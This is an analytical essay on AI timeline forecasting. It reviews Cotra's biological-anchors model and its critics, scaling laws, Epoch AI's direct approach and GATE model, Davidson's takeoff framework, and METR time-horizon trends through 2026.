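Cotra's median is 3 × 10³⁴, about a seventh of this, presumably because she drew the inputs from ranges instead of using one central value for each. That difference is small compared with the effect of the horizon, which Cotra called her largest source of uncertainty. Moving the horizon from one second to 32 years multiplies the answer by a billion.

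Her case for long horizons rests on how quickly people learn. She thought that to transform the economy, a machine would have to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as a person, and that standard training methods were much less efficient. Researchers might have to train a model to be good at learning. Each training sample would then be a whole episode of learning something new. Evolution, which selected animals over entire generations, may have needed months or years for each comparison between them.

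Cotra also gave reasons why shorter horizons might be enough. A model can imitate human experts, whose behaviour reflects long experience, or it can chain many short steps of reasoning. Skills learned over short periods also sometimes carry over to longer ones. For example, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat professional players in games of 20 minutes or more, though its developers had trained it with a horizon of about two minutes.

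### The genome and evolution anchors

The genome anchor uses the same long horizon but needs far fewer samples, because it assumes only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, one for each byte in human DNA. Evolution searched through compact genomes instead of adjusting every synapse separately, and researchers might find a similar shortcut.

Cotra tested this idea on a smaller problem, a model that learns new video games as quickly as people do. With 3 × 10⁹ parameters, 10¹¹ FLOP/s and a horizon of one hour, her neural-network formula gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at her 2020 prices. Unsurprisingly, nobody had spent that much. If the genome set the number of samples instead, training would have cost $2 million to $3 million. Researchers had tried to build such models and failed, which she took as substantial evidence against the genome anchor.

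For evolution, Cotra assumed that a typical ancestor had a nervous system like a nematode's, a tiny worm that she credits with 10⁴ FLOP/s. She put the population at 10²¹ and the time since the first neurons at about 10¹⁶ seconds:

10⁴ × 10²¹ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

An engineer could surely avoid much of evolution's waste, but Cotra did not lower the figure to account for this. She had also left out some computation that might be needed, such as simulating the chemistry of very early animals, and she treated the two omissions as offsetting each other.

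### From FLOP to dates

Cotra used three trends to turn these totals into dates. She expected algorithmic progress to halve the computation a given task requires about every two and a half years. She put hardware at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020 and expected that figure to double about every two and a half years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP.

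A simplified calculation shows when the medium-horizon anchor becomes affordable. It leaves out the limits that Cotra placed on algorithmic and hardware progress. Twenty-five years contain ten periods of two and a half years, so by 2045 each of those trends has produced a gain of about 1,000. Spending has reached its ceiling, which is around $440 billion if American GDP grows by 3% a year:

Required in 2045: 3 × 10³⁴ ÷ 1,000 = 3 × 10³¹ FLOP

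Affordable in 2045: 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar × $4.4 × 10¹¹ = 4.4 × 10³¹ FLOP

The run is barely affordable. Cotra did the same calculation for the whole distribution, finding for each year the probability that someone would be willing to pay for the required computation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), her model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

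### The 2022 revision

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she moved her median from 2050 to 2040. Her probability by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, and her probability by 2050 rose from 50% to 60%.

The most important reason was that Cotra had lowered her target. She had originally envisioned a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, including scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of developing AI, since the resulting systems could then help build more general ones. AI development also seemed easier to learn through quick feedback, because programmers have left an enormous record of their work online and a computer can often check code immediately. Her main reason for expecting long horizons had been that a model would need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does, and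 automating AI development might not require that.

She also gave more weight to simply making language models as large as brains. Profitable AI products would attract money for further research, and AI might speed up that research. The original trends had ignored both effects. Deep learning had continued to improve with scale, and models had beaten forecasters' expectations on some tests. She also decided that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated.

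DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments of 2022 pushed her the other way. They indicated that the number of training samples should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, instead of to their 0.8th power. A model the size of a brain would then need more training data, and so more computation. Readers found this strange, because Chinchilla's method reached any given level of performance with less computation, and developers could still use the old method if they preferred it. The readers seem right unless there is an independent reason to fix the size of the model, and Cotra's only such reason was the comparison with the brain.

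### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had criticized that comparison in 2021. He thought the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the first from a graph, but they know little about the second and almost nothing about the third. Ignorance of either is enough to make the predicted date unreliable.

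Brains and computers compute very differently. Neurons are so slow that a mental task lasting half a second can involve only about a hundred steps in sequence, however many cells work at once. A computer can perform a billion steps in sequence, and it can imitate parallel work by doing the pieces in turn, but, as von Neumann had noted, slow parts working in parallel can't always imitate sequential work. There is therefore no fixed conversion rate between the brain's operations and a chip's. Learning has the same problem, because evolution, a child and a training program each improve by different amounts with the same computation. Even perfectly measured anchors could therefore give estimates that are wrong by many powers of ten.

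Yudkowsky compared the method to noticing that a brain uses 20 watts and predicting human-level AI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts. The number is correct, and brains and computers both need power, but it can't be used to predict the date.

Yudkowsky's historical example was Moravec. In Yudkowsky's fictional dialogue, the Moravec of 1988 combines his estimate of the brain's computing power with a graph of steady growth in supercomputer speeds, and concludes that human-level AI will arrive around 2010. Computers reached the predicted speeds on time, but without producing human-level AI. Yudkowsky also observed that forecasts of this kind tend to predict AI about thirty years after they are made.

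A defender of Cotra can answer that she added training, which Moravec left out. According to Alexander's account, quoted in *Bio Anchors*, Yudkowsky accepted that this was one of Moravec's mistakes. In that account, he also thought that the right figure for training lay between those for a human childhood and evolution, and that new ideas would move the field towards the childhood figure. But the range runs from 10²⁴ FLOP for childhood to 10⁴¹ for evolution, and nothing in biology shows how fast researchers will move along it.

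He expected a date earlier than 2050. He argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, thousands of well-funded researchers would probably find better ones before then.

### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, answered that most of this criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made, about how people would develop transformative AI and how closely its date would follow her compute estimates. He gives his own reading in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (Karnofsky), where he accepts most of the weaknesses critics had pointed out.

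On this reading, Cotra estimated when people could afford to produce transformative AI using known methods and enormous amounts of trial and error. If somebody finds a cleverer method first, the AI will come earlier, so her dates work best as a rough upper limit on when it will arrive. Her view of the evolution anchor fits this reading, since she thought that much computation, or less, would very likely be enough.

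Yudkowsky shows that the anchors can't identify a year, because Cotra had no evidence that could distinguish a requirement of 10²⁹ FLOP from one of 10³⁵, a difference of decades in her model. Karnofsky shows, more narrowly but still usefully, that anyone confident that human-level AI is more than a century away has to explain why training with about as much computation as evolution used would fail, or why computing will stop getting cheaper well before then.

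However, an outer limit gives no reason to think that early dates are unlikely. Cotra's model put only about 10% on the years up to 2031, and a reader could easily take this as evidence that the 2020s were fairly safe. Karnofsky's defence doesn't cover this low figure, which rested mainly on the weights she gave the anchors and the slow trends she assumed.

### Cotra's inputs in 2026

Five years of data are enough to check most of the trends. The table compares her assumptions for 2025 with the training run for xAI's Grok 4, the largest that year whose size is roughly known. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, estimated that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

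| Input | Cotra's 2020 assumption for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion | About $500 million |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 5–7 × 10¹⁷ on rented H100 chips |
| Size of the largest run | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Fall in required compute since 2020 | 4-fold | About 240-fold, at 3 times a year |

The rental figure assumes $2 to $3 an hour and 40% of peak speed. Companies that own their chips can pay less, which helps to explain how xAI got so much computation for its money. Cotra's forecast of the largest run was very good, given that such runs had grown more than a thousandfold in five years. Her original price estimate was also better than her 2022 revision, which implied about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar by 2025. Her forecast of the pace of hardware improvement was about right too. Her doubling time is equivalent to multiplying performance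 by 1.32 each year, and CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, quotes a 2023 finding by Epoch AI that puts the figure at about 1.35.

Cotra's largest error was to underestimate algorithmic progress. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data to check a later version of the model. Cotra had expected effective compute, which is physical FLOP multiplied by gains in efficiency, to grow 3.6 times a year. It grew about 10.7 times a year, because physical computation alone grew 3.6 times and efficiency grew 3 times, where she had expected efficiency to grow only about 1.3 times. On these figures, algorithms account for roughly three-quarters of the gap. Much of the rest comes from companies running their chips for longer on each model, which she had ignored.

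Cotra had warned readers that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress of the model's four main parts. She relied mainly on one study, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured the computation needed to match AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012. By 2019 the best program needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a longer halving time of two and a half years, arguing that researchers could aim directly at a narrow test like this one but not at transformative AI.

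Her adjustment explains only part of the error. If the computing power needed had halved every 16 months, the gain by 2025 would have been 13-fold, far short of 240-fold. Alexander blames the choice of task, because matching AlexNet was easy by then and researchers had already found most of the large efficiency gains, while there was much more room for improvement at the frontier. The figure of 3 times a year is uncertain, because other ways of measuring algorithmic progress give different rates.

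The blogger Nostalgebraist had pointed out early that Cotra's elaborate model depended on a few loosely supported numbers, including this one. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (Hobbhahn, 2022) reran the model with different inputs and found 2025 to 2040 the most likely period. It also criticised Cotra for giving the halving times single values. If she had treated them as uncertain, as she did the anchors, her model would have assigned more probability to early dates.

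### Whether one wrong number explains the forecast

Tom Davidson published a later version of the model in 2023, and his own figures gave a predicted date of 2043. When Crox used Epoch AI's figures instead, the date moved to 2030. Alexander concludes that Cotra's framework was sound but that one bad input spoiled its forecast.

This persuasively explains how the model behaves, but it doesn't show that 2030 is correct. Nobody has built transformative AI by Cotra's definition, and the world economy is still growing at around 3% a year. Alexander compares her median with current opinion, which in his summary runs from the late 2020s to the 2040s. If progress stalls, 2052 could still be the better forecast.

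A commenter on Astral Codex Ten also points out that Cotra's 2022 revision brought the median forward by ten years, and that none of her changes was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Reasonable people could therefore have got much earlier dates from the same framework by adjusting other inputs, so the error in the rate of algorithmic progress can't be the whole explanation.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, goes further, arguing that averaging several estimates helps only if each one has some connection to the truth, and that an anchor consisting almost entirely of worm brains should have cast doubt on the process behind the others. Alexander replies in effect that the extremes cancel out, since removing every anchor except the medium-horizon one barely changes the result. This defends the median, but it also means that the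 other five anchors contributed little to it, though they made the forecast look more thorough.

The two also disagree about whether the new methods Yudkowsky predicted have arrived. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting models compute for longer before they answer. The LessWrong reply describes this as the kind of shift Yudkowsky predicted, because it breaks the link between a model's ability and the computation used to train it. Alexander considers the change too small to count. Cotra's model doesn't account for it, but developers still use neural networks trained at great expense on text, much as she expected.

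Evidence about Cotra's horizons is harder to interpret than Alexander suggests. He argues that the shortest horizon is already ruled out, because the research group METR finds that AI systems can complete tasks that take people hours, yet transformative AI has not appeared. But METR measures the length of the tasks a trained model can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon is the wait for feedback during training. Developers trained these models mostly to predict the next token, where feedback is almost immediate. The models' success on longer tasks therefore supports the short-horizon anchor more than the others.

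### Beyond the lifetime anchor

Training runs passed 10²⁴ FLOP by 2022, when Google used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ on its language model PaLM. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the lifetime figure. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is the right estimate for the brain, developers have now trained a single model with hundreds of times the computation a brain performs during childhood, and the model still can't do everything an adult can.

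This rules out the simplest version of the anchor, in which current methods learn as efficiently as a child. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens, which would take a person roughly 150,000 years to read. A better learning method might still reach human-level intelligence with a lifetime's computation of 10²⁴ FLOP, and part of a child's advantage may come from evolution, whose computation the anchor leaves out. The brain may also do more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but even at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s the lifetime total would be 10²⁶ FLOP, which Grok 4's training also exceeded.

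Cotra's adjusted median of 10²⁸ FLOP for the lifetime anchor assumed the algorithms of 2020, so a fair comparison with later training runs must include algorithmic progress since then. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, ten times the adjusted median. It therefore exceeded the values that held more than half of the lifetime anchor's probability, though the distribution has a long tail of higher values.

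If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, the largest runs will reach the short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP in about 2027 and the medium-horizon median around the end of 2030. The second date agrees with Crox's. Cotra gave those two anchors half of her weight, so the next few years should test her estimates of the required compute much more severely than the last six have.

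## Estimates based on trained AI models

By 2022 developers had trained enough language models of different sizes to show how performance improves with computing power. Forecasters could extrapolate from those results without estimating how much computation a brain does. They still had to decide how good a model must be to match people, and their estimates of the computing power needed differ by many powers of ten.

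### How loss falls with parameters and data

A language model in training reads text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6.

Researchers average the loss over a large body of text and express it in nats per token, where a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms. DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments used a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A model guessing at random among them has a loss of about 10.37, which *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses as the starting value.

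For those experiments, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models in 2022 and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the minimum that remains however much computing is used, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. Researchers call a formula like this a scaling law.

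The values that Hoffmann's team published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, and fitted the formula again:

loss = 1.8172 + 482 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2,085 ÷ D^0.3658

Chinchilla itself makes a good example. It had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to improve it:

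compute = 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP

loss = 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974 nats per token

At this loss, the model's uncertainty is on average equivalent to a choice among seven equally likely tokens. At the floor, the choice would be among about six. Chinchilla's loss is only 0.157 above the floor.

Hoffmann's team got the wrong values because the program searching for the best ones stopped too early. The program also produced confidence intervals so narrow that Besiroglu and colleagues calculated they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original values implied that developers should use about 70 training tokens per parameter. The corrected values give about 20, which is consistent with the team's two other methods and with the ratio they used to train Chinchilla.

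The same mistake may explain another discrepancy. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that for a budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, Hoffmann's results give an optimal size of 40 billion parameters with one dataset and 73 billion with another. The corrected formula gives about 72 billion for the same budget, so the choice of dataset may matter much less than it seemed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports the basic advice. The exponents α and β are nearly equal, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes as budgets grow.

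That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but developers also have to pay to run the model. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers now often train small models on far more text than the ratio calls for, because small models are cheaper to run. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

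### The direct approach

The scaling law predicts loss, which doesn't directly measure what a model can do. Epoch AI's "direct approach" connects the two by estimating how much text a judge would have to read before recognising that a model wrote it. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) start with an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely the model and a human expert are to write each token. Each token gives this judge a little evidence, equal on average to the model's remaining loss.

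Suppose the judge starts at even odds and stops at 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1. Reaching those odds takes ln 9, or 2.2 nats, of evidence. The evidence points the right way nine times in ten and the wrong way once, so its average net value when the judge stops is 0.8 × 2.2, or 1.76 nats. For Chinchilla:

tokens needed = 1.76 ÷ 0.157 ≈ 11

The ideal judge would therefore recognise Chinchilla's writing after about eight words. Halving the remaining loss doubles the time the judge needs, according to *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*.

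Real people are much slower, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the result by a slowdown factor. Epoch AI polled its staff on this factor and used a median of 53, with 15th and 85th percentiles of about 10 and 290. At the median, a person would need about 600 tokens to recognise Chinchilla. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring the factor by having volunteers reveal a text word by word until they were 90% sure who wrote it, but had no such measurements for their forecast.

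They also needed a length of text at which passing for human would matter. Epoch AI chose scientific papers, which average about 5,600 tokens, because AI that could do science would probably transform the economy. Working backwards from that length gives the required loss:

remaining loss = 1.76 × 53 ÷ 5,600 ≈ 0.017 nats per token

Under the corrected scaling law, reaching this loss takes at least about 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Hoffmann's original values, on which Epoch AI based its forecast, give about 10³¹ FLOP, nearly 70 times as much.

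The compute estimate is also very sensitive to the other inputs. Requiring ten times as much text multiplies it by about 400,000, and assuming a judge ten times slower divides it by the same factor. Epoch AI's staff gave an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for the length of text required, so the forecast depended mostly on two internal polls.

Epoch AI then lowered the requirements because it considered the method an upper bound. It moved each estimate two-sevenths of the way, in powers of ten, towards 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run at the time. For example, a requirement of 10³² FLOP became 10³⁰. Combined with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms, the lowered requirements gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median of 2029. Epoch AI said the model illustrated what extrapolation implies and did not represent its overall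 view.

### Why imitation gives only a rough upper bound

Barnett and Besiroglu argue that if nobody can distinguish a model's work from an expert's, the model must be at least as competent as the expert. The reverse isn't true, because a program can play Go very well in a style no person would use. Perfect imitation is therefore one way to match people, and other ways may need less computing power. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* adds that the method is not a claim about how developers will actually train such models. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) calls the result a conditional forecast of an upper bound, since it holds only if scaling laws continue.

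The main weakness is that imitating text is different from doing the work it describes. A scientific paper reports experiments that may have taken months, and a reader usually can't tell from the text alone whether they happened. A model could write 5,600 convincing tokens about results it had invented. Barnett and Besiroglu allow in principle for a judge with unlimited time and tools, who might repeat the experiments and catch this. But the slowdown factor represents people who miss most of the evidence, possibly including evidence about whether the science is right.

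Average loss also gives little weight to rare mistakes. One wrong step can ruin a proof, but it barely affects the average over thousands of ordinary words. And developers now train the most useful models, such as chatbots, to give helpful answers rather than to sound like typical human writers. This often makes their prose easier to recognise as machine-written without making their programming any worse.

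The extrapolation also goes far beyond the data. The largest model in the recovered Chinchilla data had 16 billion parameters, while the one in the example above would have about 46 trillion. It would need some 600 trillion tokens, twice the world's usable stock of public human writing as estimated by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues in 2024. The model's loss has to come within 0.017 nats of the floor, E, but the standard error on E is 0.03 nats. If some of the floor comes from the training method's limitations and not from the unpredictability of text, a good judge could recognise the model however large it became.

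### Davidson's gap between partial and full automation

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, related training compute directly to the share of human work that AI could do, without using loss. He used Cotra's distribution of training requirements. His central assumption was that, with 2020 algorithms, 10³⁶ FLOP would be enough to train AI that could perform all cognitive tasks, and 10³² FLOP would be enough for 20% of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. AI had to do the tasks "readily", meaning that organisations could profitably adapt their work to use the AI within a year if they made this a priority.

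The two figures differ by a factor of 10,000, and the size of this gap largely determines how suddenly AI would transform the economy. Davidson thought any factor from 10 to 100 million was plausible, because his evidence conflicted.

| Evidence | Gap it suggests |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 used about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and two more improvements of that size might be enough | About 100,000 |
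| People with larger brains score slightly higher on IQ tests, on average | About 100 |
| Some tasks may need months of experience per training sample, while others need seconds | More than 100,000 |

The IQ argument extrapolates from a small difference between people to a brain ten times normal size, an extrapolation Davidson admits is heroic. The comparison of GPT models is probably better evidence, though it depends on his impression of how much the models improved.

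In a simple version of the model, effective compute roughly triples each year through progress in algorithms, hardware and spending, which Cotra also tracked, so crossing the gap takes eight years. Modelling investment more carefully lengthens this to 12 years. Davidson then includes AI's effect in speeding up research on algorithms and chips, which shortens it to about five years. When he varies all the inputs at random, the median is three years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5.

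AI raises output in Davidson's model because people can concentrate on the tasks it can't yet do. If AI automates half of all tasks, workers can move to the other half and double their output there. Cheap AI labour can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did, which might raise total output by up to another factor of four. The tasks still done by people limit the gain, but Davidson had only weak evidence for how much.

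A smaller gap makes the change much faster. If the gap were 100-fold instead of 10,000-fold, developers could cross it in two or three years by spending more, even without help from AI. A lower requirement for full automation also brings the date forward and leaves less room for a large gap. Davidson's median date of 2043 was ten years earlier than the date Cotra's model gave for the same requirements. He kept her assumption about algorithmic progress and calculated that a faster rate would bring the date forward by two to five years.

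If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year from Grok 4's 10²⁹ FLOP, the largest training runs will reach Davidson's 20% threshold in 2028 and full automation in 2032, not counting any research done by AI. But nobody has a good way to measure what share of cognitive tasks AI can readily perform, so even the 2028 date will be hard to check.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI extended this approach to the world economy in *GATE* (2025). In the model, an imaginary planner divides the economy's output between consumption, ordinary investment, AI chips and research to make people as well off as possible over time. More training compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, which raises output and pays for more chips.

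The default setting puts full automation at 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP, and users can choose anything from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. The model starts in 2025 with AI and other computing able to do 10% of tasks and a largest training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Full automation is then 10.8 powers of ten away. By default, further automation begins only in the last 55% of that distance, at about 10³⁰·⁶ FLOP, and then proceeds steadily:

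share automated = 10% + 90% × (log₁₀ compute − 30.6) ÷ 5.9

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 percentage points to the share of tasks AI could do, so at 10³³·⁵ FLOP it could do a little over half of all tasks. If the user lowers the requirement for full automation to 10³³ FLOP, further automation begins at 10²⁹ FLOP and each tenfold increase adds about 22 points. A lower requirement therefore makes automation earlier and faster, as in Davidson's model.

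The default threshold looks too high. Epoch AI took 10³⁶·⁵ from Cotra's estimates, which assumed 2020 algorithms, but *GATE* measures algorithmic progress from 2025 and does not appear to correct for the five years in between. If algorithms became 240 times more efficient in that time, the equivalent figure is about 10³⁴. With the default settings, further automation starts at about 7,000 times Grok 4's training compute, which is hard to reconcile with the amount of programming that language models already do.

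Delays in moving data between chips could also severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP, according to work by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph that *GATE* cites. By default, the model assumes that algorithms can become at most 10,000 times more efficient, and even then a run of 10³¹ FLOP would count as only 10³⁵. To make up the rest, developers would need faster connections between chips, different training methods or a great deal of computing when the trained AI is used.

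The planner's budget is also far larger than real investment. According to Epoch AI, the model's recommended investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, more than a fifth of world output, while actual commitments such as OpenAI's Stargate project were around $500 billion. Epoch AI concluded that the world might be underinvesting far more than it had thought. But by default, the model assumes that the planner knows exactly how much compute automation will take and counts every benefit to society, while real investors risk that automation won't work or that competitors will collect the profits.

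### Training compute since GPT-4

These estimates need figures for actual training runs, which have become harder to get. OpenAI described GPT-3's training in detail but kept GPT-4's size secret, and most of its competitors now do the same. Outsiders estimate the compute from the number of chips, how long they ran and how fully they were used.

| Model | Year | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
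| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra | 2023 | About 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | Probably more than 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | About 5 × 10²⁶ |

The Llama figure is the most reliable, because Meta published it along with the model's size and training data. No equally reliable figure is public for the newest closed models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, so outsiders cannot tell whether the trend in the table has continued.

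Newer models don't always take more compute to train. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. But GPT-5 was better at most difficult tasks, because OpenAI had put more effort into reinforcement learning. In this stage, a model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the model is adjusted to make successful attempts more likely. At the time, spending more on reinforcement learning improved models more than a larger run of ordinary text prediction did.

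Reinforcement learning weakens forecasts based on loss, since Hoffmann's formula covers only the prediction of text. Reinforcement learning had taken up a small part of most training budgets, but xAI reported spending about as much compute on it for Grok 4 as on the earlier text-prediction stage. The budget can't keep shifting this way for long, because once reinforcement learning takes up most of a run, increasing it much further requires a larger run.

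Letting an AI model compute for longer before it answers can also replace some training, a possibility Cotra's model left out. *GATE* assumes by default that 100 times as much running compute can substitute for ten times as much training compute, up to a limit of 100,000 times as much running compute. On that assumption, a company could match the results of a training run up to about 300 times larger, but each answer would take far more compute.

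### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, though they measure different things. Over three years, the lowest rate gives a 27-fold gain and the highest a 216,000-fold gain.

| Gain per year | What researchers held fixed |
|---|---|
| About 3 times | How well a model predicts text |
| About 6 times | A model's combined score on many tests of ability |
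| 16 to 60 times | A level of ability that a leading model had already reached |

Anson Ho and colleagues obtained the rate of about 3 in 2024 by comparing language models released since 2012. Their measure leaves out improvements, such as reinforcement learning, that help a model solve problems without making it better at predicting text. Ho and other researchers found the higher rate of about 6 in 2025, using a scale that combines scores from many tests. The scale captures some of the effect of later training, but developers can also raise their models' scores by preparing them for the tests.

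Aaron Scher's estimate of 16 to 60 times, also from 2025, measures how quickly competitors reduce the compute needed to match an ability that a leading company's model already has. They can copy known methods and train small models on text generated by larger ones, so some of the saving depends on a large training run that someone else paid for. The rate is useful for predicting when an existing ability will take little compute to reproduce. It would exaggerate progress towards an ability that no model has yet, because there is no stronger model to learn from.

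Even the lowest rate depends on the scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) shows that the computing power saved by Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data, compared with an earlier OpenAI rule that favoured larger models, depends on the training budget. A rate from large models may therefore not apply to small ones, and today's rate may not hold for runs a thousand times larger.

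### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

Because much about training compute is now unknown, many forecasters instead extrapolate the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve of how each system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The system's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve falls to 50%.

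Outsiders can measure the horizon of any model they can use, even if its developer publishes nothing about the training. The horizon also reflects the combined effect of every source of improvement, including reinforcement learning and longer thinking before an answer. Its units have a practical meaning, since an employer can picture a four-hour task more easily than 10²⁶ FLOP or a loss of 1.9.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
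|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The figures up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In the January data, the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter horizon, which requires a model to succeed 80% of the time.

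Small differences in the doubling time shift the forecast dates considerably. If the horizon started at 12 hours in February 2026 and doubled every four months, it would reach a working month of 167 hours in about May 2027 and a working year of 2,000 hours in the summer of 2028. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach those lengths in the spring of 2028 and the middle of 2030.

METR can no longer measure the leading models well, so the trend is hardest to check now, when its predictions matter most. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are long enough, and it has published no horizons for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 4. New tasks are expensive to make because METR needs to know how long they take people, and a month-long task takes up a month of a skilled person's time.

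The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They have clear goals, a computer can score many of them, and they need little knowledge of a particular company or its customers. A 50% success rate may be acceptable for writing a program that somebody will test anyway, but not for running a payroll.

Current models do clearly better on well-defined problems than on open-ended work. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

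Forecasts based on task length also depend on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In both families, time horizon rises with training compute in a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope. In the paper's theoretical model, halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of the horizon. Two families of fairly small models are limited evidence, but if the relationship holds, the trend in task length will last only as long as companies can pay for rapid growth in compute.

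### The range of current forecasts

Forecasters who expect the recent trend to continue give dates in the next few years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that if the trend holds, AI could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. Both companies know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but they also benefit when investors and customers expect rapid progress.

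In July 2026, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reported much later dates. Assuming that general AI arrives before 2100, the median AI expert surveyed expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (a person with a strong forecasting record) expected it in 2047.

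The forecasts disagree partly because they define their targets differently. The institute asked about a system better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas OpenAI's target concerns research in one field. A company could automate AI research years before a machine could do everything a lawyer or a head teacher does. The institute says recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

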